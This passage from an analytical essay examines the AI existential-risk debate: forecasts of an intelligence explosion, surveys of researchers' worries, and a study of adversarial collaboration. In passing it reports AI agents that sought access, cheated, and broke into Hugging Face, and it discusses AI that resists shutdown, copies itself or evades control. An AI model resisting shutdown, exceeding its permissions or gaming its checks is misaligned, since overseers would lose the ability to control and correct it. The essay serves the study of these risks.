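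If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. With 90 per cent automated it would be 10 times as fast, and with 99 per cent, 100 times. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate. According to InfoCom, the authors acknowledge that these tasks, a shortage of computing hardware or diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent an explosion. But they also say preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome some of these obstacles.

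Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, examined the mathematics a month earlier in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He was interested in growth so fast that, on paper, capability would become infinite at a definite date. For example, if AI capability doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into

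12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Ord found such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He emphasised the time each pass through the loop takes. If training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, say, infinitely many generations can't fit into five years. But this limit isn't very reassuring, because growth can still be faster than exponential. If successive three-month generations improved capability by factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on, capability would be 64 times as high after nine months and about 32,000 times as high after fifteen.

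This dispute is more technical than those of 2016 or 2023, because someone can measure how long each generation takes and how much it improves on the last. But outsiders depend on AI companies for most of the data. The paper proposes, among other measures, placing auditors inside the companies and requiring the companies to report how much research they have automated. These measures would help critics of the forecast as much as its supporters. It also proposes that governments be able to limit the pace of development, which requires a judgement about how much progress to give up for how much safety.

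HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun did not take part in the paper. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that develops a different approach, in which a system learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed permanently fixing part of such a system's objective, so that the system could not change it by learning. That is a design for the safeguards he had in mind in 2019. Nobody has built such a machine with human-level abilities, so nobody knows whether the safeguards would hold. Even if he is right about language models, they can do damage long before they match people at everything.

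### Where the disputes became more technical

The table sorts the main claims by kind. Where a claim fits more than one kind, it is listed under the one that mattered most to the argument.

| Year | Claim | Kind | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Etzioni: few experts see a threat | Appeal to authority | His poll did not ask about threats |
| 2016 | Etzioni: superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | Forecast | Open |
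| 2016 | Dafoe and Russell: a process more intelligent than its designers could be unpredictable and irreversible | Technical premise | Unpredictable behaviour is common; the rest is open |
| 2016 | Dafoe and Russell: leading scientists recognised the risk | Appeal to authority | True, but not evidence of how such a system would behave |
| 2019 | Russell: a fixed goal can give a machine reason to resist shutdown | Technical premise | True in his model; agents in 2026 sought access but sometimes gave up their own runs |
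| 2019 | LeCun: safeguards can prevent this | Technical premise | Supported for today's models by OpenAI's own tests; open for more capable ones |
| 2019 | LeCun: nobody would be stupid enough to omit them | Forecast | Wrong in at least one test |
| 2019 | LeCun: no existing system is autonomous | Technical premise | No longer true |
| 2019 | Bengio: a 99.9 per cent chance of success may satisfy some people and not others | Value judgement | Unresolved |
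| 2023 | Ng: he cannot see how AI could cause extinction | Appeal to authority | A route to loss of control is clearer; the later steps are not |
| 2023 | Ng: GPT-4 does not pursue a goal at any cost | Technical premise | Supported for his test; later agents behaved differently |
| 2023 | Lazar, Howard and Narayanan: runaway AI needs an unforeseen advance | Forecast | Less secure |
| 2023 | Lazar, Howard and Narayanan: more urgent harms deserve more weight | Value judgement | Unresolved |
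| 2024 | Bengio: nobody can guarantee that a very capable AI will behave well | Technical premise | Still true |
| 2024 | Bengio: surveys show that the risk is not tiny | Appeal to authority | Depends on whether the estimates mean anything |
| 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others: automated research could accelerate itself | Technical premise | Measurable, but companies hold most of the data |
| 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others: years of progress could take months | Forecast | Open |
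| 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others: governments should be able to limit the pace | Value judgement | Unresolved |
| 2026 | LeCun: language models will not reach human-level intelligence | Forecast | Open |

The disputes over how AI systems behave became more technical. In 2016 the two sides argued over who believed what. In 2019 they argued about a model with a few explicit assumptions, and each objection from LeCun and Zador changed one of them. By 2026 specialists could ask which part of an agent's training had encouraged it to cheat, and how much a particular safeguard reduced the cheating. LeCun can no longer say that autonomous systems are too remote to discuss, and people who expect every agent to protect itself have to explain why some did not.

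Researchers have made much less progress on the steps between a loss of control and extinction. Prominent people have changed their minds about them, but that does not explain how the steps would happen. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) also quotes his warning that most people could die. His reversal is a reason to look at the evidence again, particularly for anyone who trusted his earlier optimism. But other specialists cannot check his forecast without knowing how he expects people to lose control and why they could not regain it.

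## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers have found

The people who argue about AI risk in public are mostly famous and may not be typical of their field. In June and July 2024, a group at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 researchers who had published on AI and related subjects to learn what others in the field thought. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 of the replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and they believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

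More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Some were social scientists who study AI, or scientists from other fields who use it in their research, so probably only a few had helped to build the most advanced models. The paper dates from March 2026, and some of the results were public by April 2025, but the respondents gave their opinions in the summer of 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Some have probably changed their minds since.

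### Who should answer for AI systems

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for what those systems do. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects on to users. The survey also found that 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a 2023 poll.

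The result suggests that many researchers accept something like a special responsibility, but they may have meant different things by their answers. A mathematician who studies why neural networks learn may not count herself among the people who create AI systems, and other respondents may have thought of the creators as companies. "Held responsible" also suggests blame or damages after something has gone wrong rather than a duty to prevent it. A researcher can also agree with the statement without accepting any duty about what she tells the public.

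The UCL team also asked respondents to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all things other people do with AI. Fewer respondents blamed the technology or its makers. For example, 5.1 per cent named hype, 3.9 per cent the concentration of power and 3.2 per cent the profit motive. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as some evidence that researchers believe in a division of moral labour, in which scientists do the research and society is responsible for how it is used.

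But the two results are compatible, because a researcher who worries most about swindlers can still think a company should be held responsible for selling them a program that writes perfect fraudulent emails. Griffin, Green and Welie likewise found that developers felt responsible for more than their role required.

### How many worry most about extinction

The UCL team put only 3.4 per cent of the written answers under existential risk, and described this as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative dangers. The figure depends heavily on how they sorted the answers. They gave each answer up to three of 51 categories, and four of the other categories cover closely related worries: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent), safety (1.6 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Their example of disempowerment is a respondent's fear of the "eventual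 disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which many people would call an existential risk.

The five categories add up to 12 per cent, but some answers fell into more than one of them. If every answer in the other four categories also belonged to alignment and control, only 4 per cent of answers would fall into any of the five. The categories about use add up to 26.8 per cent, and the team reports that nearly 25 per cent of answers fell into at least one of them, so few answers can have fallen into several. If the five categories overlapped to a similar degree, about 11 per cent of answers concerned advanced AI, its safety or people's loss of control.

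That is more than three times the reported figure, and slightly more than the 10.6 per cent for malicious use, the largest single category. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about use, which together are still more than twice as common as this group. Not all the answers in this group were about extinction. One respondent in the alignment category worried that people would use AI for important decisions without knowing whether it served their interests.

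In 2024, losing control of AI was the main worry of a minority of researchers, perhaps closer to 10% than 3%. Some of the answers about malicious use also concern AI safety in the broad sense, since a researcher who fears that terrorists will make a pathogen with a chatbot's help is worried about a catastrophe, though not one caused by a rogue AI.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype. But those who thought AGI inevitable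 were also much more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### The five per cent estimate

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, asked about extinction much more directly. In 2023 it had 2,778 researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Half of them said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

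*Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents to an AI Impacts survey put that risk above 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Asked how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for people, 38 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10 per cent.

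Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task would eventually be built, which not every researcher believes. An answer to such a question is a conditional probability. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, they put the overall risk from it at 5 per cent. His objection is a good reason to be careful with the 38 per cent figure. It applies less to the survey's 5 per cent figure, because that question mentioned only future advances in AI.

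Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complaining that it asked people to speculate about extinction without naming any mechanism that would cause it. Others pointed out that AI Impacts gets part of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

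Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She said that her colleagues' beliefs about AI varied more than people thought, and that she had written about reasons to doubt that AI would cause extinction. Her team had also recruited from more conferences than before. These are reasonable answers to the charge of bias, and a survey can mention extinction in its questions without being dishonest. But they don't address Dietterich's other complaint, that few respondents analyse the risk carefully before giving a number and nobody asks them to justify it.

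O'Donovan and colleagues also dislike the series, because they think asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. But their own question was biased in the opposite direction, because people who have to name a single worry tend to leave out dangers they consider serious but unlikely.

Both surveys could therefore be right about the same people. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still write that misinformation worried them most. That would be odd if they meant the 5 per cent literally, because a 5 per cent chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Perhaps such people worry about harms they can already see, or perhaps the two surveys reached different people. Many respondents in 2023 may also have written 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, the survey is decent evidence that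 researchers do not dismiss the danger, but very poor evidence of how large it is.

### What researchers know of the arguments

David Krueger suspected that researchers who dismiss existential risk often don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a similar idea. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

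Field's survey drew on interviews from March 2022, in which Vael Gates gave around 100 AI experts the standard arguments about existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates noticed that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written for them to more philosophical writing. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned them into nine survey statements. Field then emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and the final sample was 111.

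Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun and Russell disagreed along roughly these lines in 2019. But Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, so many respondents probably held some beliefs from each cluster.

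Most respondents (77 per cent in the detailed results, 78 per cent in the paper's summary) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The statement is mild, and agreement with it is only weak evidence of a consensus on responsibility. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that such risks were "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that researchers should pay sensible attention to a danger that other people exaggerate.

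Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee machine. The paper's summary gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. In the detailed results, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent knew a little about it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, so the summary understates how many researchers had heard of the idea.

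Krueger's complaint still has some support, because most of the sample knew almost nothing about one of the central arguments by its usual name, and a third knew as little about the "AI alignment problem". Some may have known the argument without knowing the term, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. But a researcher who has never met the argument in any form has no technical grounds for telling the public that it is wrong.

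People who knew the safety terms were also more worried. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought that we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

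These comparisons involve few people. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so 15 per cent of them is about four people. Only a handful of respondents were safety researchers, and their average scores on all nine statements are exactly what seven people's answers would produce. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that trains people in AI safety. The fellowship also funded the survey, and Field was one of its fellows. In a sample of this size, a few people who know all the terms and are very worried can noticeably strengthen a correlation.

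Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but researchers who were already worried may also have read more about safety. People who know a subject's vocabulary are more likely to believe its claims, whether or not the claims are true. For example, people who know what a rising sign is are more likely to believe in astrology, and people who know what herd immunity is are probably more likely to trust vaccines.

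The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, including such topics as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how many variables depend on one another. It would be just as hasty to conclude from this that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Researchers may know less about topics their work doesn't require, such as Markov random fields for those who study future systems, or instrumental convergence for those who improve image classifiers. Finding out whether the arguments change researchers' minds requires giving the arguments to some and not to others. Field also tried this on a small scale, with randomly assigned readings.

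### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

The UCL group also wanted to know how researchers' confidence varies with their distance from the technology. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who developed the idea of the "certainty trough" while studying the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who designed and tested guidance systems knew how many doubtful assumptions lay behind the official figures. People who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures trusted them more. Opponents of the missiles, and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were more doubtful. The trough is this dip in uncertainty at a middle distance from the work. In AI, one might expect managers and investors to be the most confident, and the scientists who train the models and outside critics to have more doubts.

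O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers disagree with one another. They conclude that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but their results do not really show this, because people can disagree while each being certain. For example, half of a department could be sure that AGI is coming while the other half is sure that it isn't.

Two of the cited comparisons with the public don't settle the matter either. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Someone can be quite sure of that mixed judgement. When pollsters asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on publicly available text and images, 25 per cent of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of the UCL respondents. This may be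 because many members of the public had never thought about the question.

A series of interviews comes closer to a test because it included people who work on the most advanced models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former scientists at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would soon improve themselves explosively.

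Company scientists were readier than academics to believe a dramatic forecast, but this does not test MacKenzie's theory, because the theory can explain either result. If company scientists are the closest to the technology, the finding looks like the opposite of what MacKenzie would predict. But academics who are sceptical of an explosion may be entirely confident that it will not happen, so their scepticism does not show that they are uncertain. One could also argue that company scientists belong in the trough, because they are committed to their employer's product. For a fair test, researchers would have to decide in advance who counts as close, and then ask people how sure they are as well as what they believe.

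The interviews are more useful for learning what the participants expected to happen. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, because Field and colleagues sought people who had published on self-improving AI, attended workshops on related topics or been recommended as having thought deeply about it. Krueger, one of the three interviewers, has also warned about existential risk for years.

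Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. Their reasons were mostly commercial. Selling access to such a system helps a company's competitors and uses computing power that could speed up its own research. Others said that companies need revenue and will have to sell their best models. If the majority is right, the public will depend even more on company scientists, because academics will not be able to examine these systems. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all supported measures to make companies more open.

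### Calls to slow down

Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November 2026, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey was almost certainly one by the online publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2 per cent wanted companies to slow down, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups add up to 54.9 per cent, but "stopping" slightly overstates what the second group wanted, because the suspension would be temporary.

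Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, a sample this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be from 45 to 65 per cent. The timing may also have affected the answers. The survey opened three days after Hinton, Bengio and others published their warning about an intelligence explosion, and about a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

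The question behind this result and the one in the UCL survey measure different things, so comparing them does not show that researchers have become more cautious. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to the UCL survey in 2024 said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said that it should. But someone who does not want AI to advance as fast as possible may be happy with the present speed.

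The surveys' findings on the main risks are also hard to compare. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9 per cent said the greatest risk of the next ten years was misuse by people, 28.2 per cent said structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 per cent said AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. The last figure is well above the combined 11 per cent or so in the UCL survey. Researchers may have become more worried about losing control of AI, but the Cybernews respondents seem to have chosen from a short list, and people pick most options more often from a short list than they mention them when answering in their own words.

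Opinions about how close AGI is may have changed more. The Decoder describes a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics, for a panel that AAAI ran between summer 2024 and spring 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that about three quarters of the respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026, only about half of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 22 per cent thought it already existed. The wording again differed between the surveys. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a lower standard than some researchers have in mind.

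Researchers' views on the pace of AI development now resemble the public's. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, in which 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. The match with the researchers' 54.9 per cent is partly a coincidence, because the two polls asked different questions in different countries. Still, the similarity makes it harder to claim that only people who know little about AI want companies to slow down.

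### Who answers surveys

| Survey or interviews | Who took part | When | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | About 100 AI experts | March 2022 | – | Machine-learning researchers preferred technical arguments to philosophical ones |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers | 2023 | About 14% | Half put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of papers | June–July 2024 | 7.6% started; 4.3% analysed | Two thirds would hold creators of AI responsible; 3.4% worry most about existential risk |
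| AAAI panel | 475 people, mostly academics | 2024–2025 | – | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Published 2025 | About 10% | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers | August–September 2025 | 14% | 20 of 25 saw automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks |
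| Cybernews | 103 researchers | October 2026 | – | 54.9% wanted to slow or suspend frontier development |

The known response rates are all low, which could matter more than sample size. If researchers who think creators should be held responsible were twice as likely to answer the UCL survey as those who don't, the true share who think so would be only half, even though two thirds of respondents agreed. A larger sample would not correct this, because the same people would still be more likely to reply.

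Nobody knows the direction of this bias. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, or they may be tired of such questions. Field points out that sceptics might not bother with a survey about safety. Mitchell also received AI Impacts' invitation and ignored it, as she generally does with unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that respondents tend to be more junior, because such surveys attract people who have fewer emails to answer and people who are keen to make their voices heard. If she is right, the surveys may miss many of the senior scientists who decide which systems to build.

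## Experiments on expert disagreement, and how accurate experts' forecasts have been

Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about existential risk, but not what would make them agree. To try to find out, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together people with very different estimates of the risk.

In 2022 the Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for concern, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

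### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up study, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were either safety researchers or more general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved this second group.

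For eight weeks the two groups debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the discussion. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly.

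In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side could list most of the other's best arguments in a survey at the end, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. But a reader commented that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

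That argument reverses one the sceptics often made, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk is about 3 per cent. If survival instead requires five such things to go right, the risk is about 97 per cent. Two people can agree on how likely each step is and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether humanity survives by default.

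### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's estimates, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, the participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how large the risk of catastrophe would be if it did. The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions.

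| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
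| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

The first question was the best at reducing disagreement. It asked whether METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, or a similar group would find these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they did not, Yael would relax a little and the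 gap would shrink to about 19.2 points. The two forecasters' combined probability that testers would find the abilities was about 22 per cent, so the expected gap is

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, and put the reduction at 5.35 per cent. Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from years passing without bad news.

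The sceptics' low initial estimates also limited how far they could expect any question to move them. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can consistently see at most a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent.

The most informative question about events by 2030, for each group, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that even people who had studied the arguments for weeks relied partly on others' judgement. One of the five researchers,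 Paul Christiano, has since become more worried.

### What the collaboration can and cannot show

The study is evidence that understanding one another's arguments is not enough to make people agree about AI risk. It is much weaker evidence against asking for technical grounds, because the participants had few new observations to discuss and the sceptics generally said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Stating the mechanism behind a claimed risk helps people see which demonstrations to look for.

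Scholars in other fields also often fail to convert their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers, for instance that each theory had evolved a bit. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often understood the problem better afterwards.

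With 22 participants, a few people's answers could move the medians noticeably. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with less extreme views might have been easier to persuade. No comparison group made forecasts without the discussions, so it is unclear how much the discussions contributed. Since only two of the sceptics were experts, the results are more informative about superforecasters and safety researchers than about disputes between AI scientists such as LeCun and Russell.

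The 5 per cent figure applies to each question separately. Participants did not say how their views would change if several surprising events all happened. A sceptic might not be worried by one AI system that evaded shutdown, but might become alarmed if another had also swung an election.

### Brief readings and reminders

Field tested a much shorter intervention as part of the survey of 111 AI experts. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned text for up to five minutes and then rated the statements again. The four texts were:

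- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarised the difficulty of aligning AI with human values
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

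Respondents were slightly more concerned after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Field found only minor changes with each text, and people responded similarly even to ones as different as Aschenbrenner's scenario and the magazine article. Respondents considered Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four.

Field took this as a sign that people hold firmly to their views of AI, which may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Before the reading, agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. If people's changes of opinion varied by about as much, the true difference between two texts would have to be about one point for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of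 detecting it. That is the difference between "neutral" and "agree", a large effect to expect from five minutes of reading. If the changes varied only half as much, the experiment could still easily miss a difference of less than half a point.

The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether Krueger was right to suspect that unfamiliarity with the arguments makes researchers sceptical. Some respondents had read their text and objected to its evidence. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line without asking whether something might interrupt it, an objection that at least identifies an assumption the writer could defend.

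Another experiment measured decisions instead of beliefs. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, which AAAI's code is modeled on, and found no difference between their decisions and a control group's.

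This sample was larger than Field's but still small enough to miss a modest effect. If half the participants saw the code, the study could reliably detect a difference in a single yes-or-no decision only if that difference exceeded about 20 percentage points, though combining answers to all 11 dilemmas would make the test more sensitive. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants faced no pressure from a manager to finish the product and no risk of expulsion from a professional society.

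Later research on other brief reminders has also been discouraging. In 2020 Kristal and colleagues reported that people who signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form were no more honest than those who signed it afterwards, although some of them had earlier reported the opposite. These results suggest that merely showing someone a professional code achieves little, which fits Mittelstadt's point about the need for enforcement, but they don't show that such codes are useless.

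### The forecasting record

If discussion does not bring experts to agree, the public can still check which of them have been right. Goldman recommended track records to novices as one kind of evidence. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems in July 2025.

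The Institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts in September 2025. On the olympiad and three other AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate.

One such surprise would prove little, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Four independent surprises would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of all four would be only 1 in 10,000. But the benchmarks were not independent, because faster progress in language models could raise the scores on all of them. The four surprises may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

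Still, the errors went in the same direction, and they have continued. In 2026 the Institute judged from newer benchmark results that the median expert on its panel still expected much slower progress than was occurring. The public has therefore had some reason to prefer experts to superforecasters on questions about what AI will soon be able to do, but also to expect faster progress than the median expert predicts. This is a poor record for a group that asks people to rely on it, though it does not support the claim that AI experts exaggerate what their systems will do.

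It also bears on another reader's argument, in the comments on the Institute's post, that if the concerned group could not persuade people chosen for their good predictions, its arguments were probably not good enough. The superforecasters' judgement deserves some weight, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that were settled within about two years. On AI they did worse than the experts, even over a similar period. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over long periods.

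### From benchmarks to catastrophe

A forecaster can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about whether it will kill people. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant intellectual work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, 20 per cent compared with 10. The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen next, such as whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether society would respond in time and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

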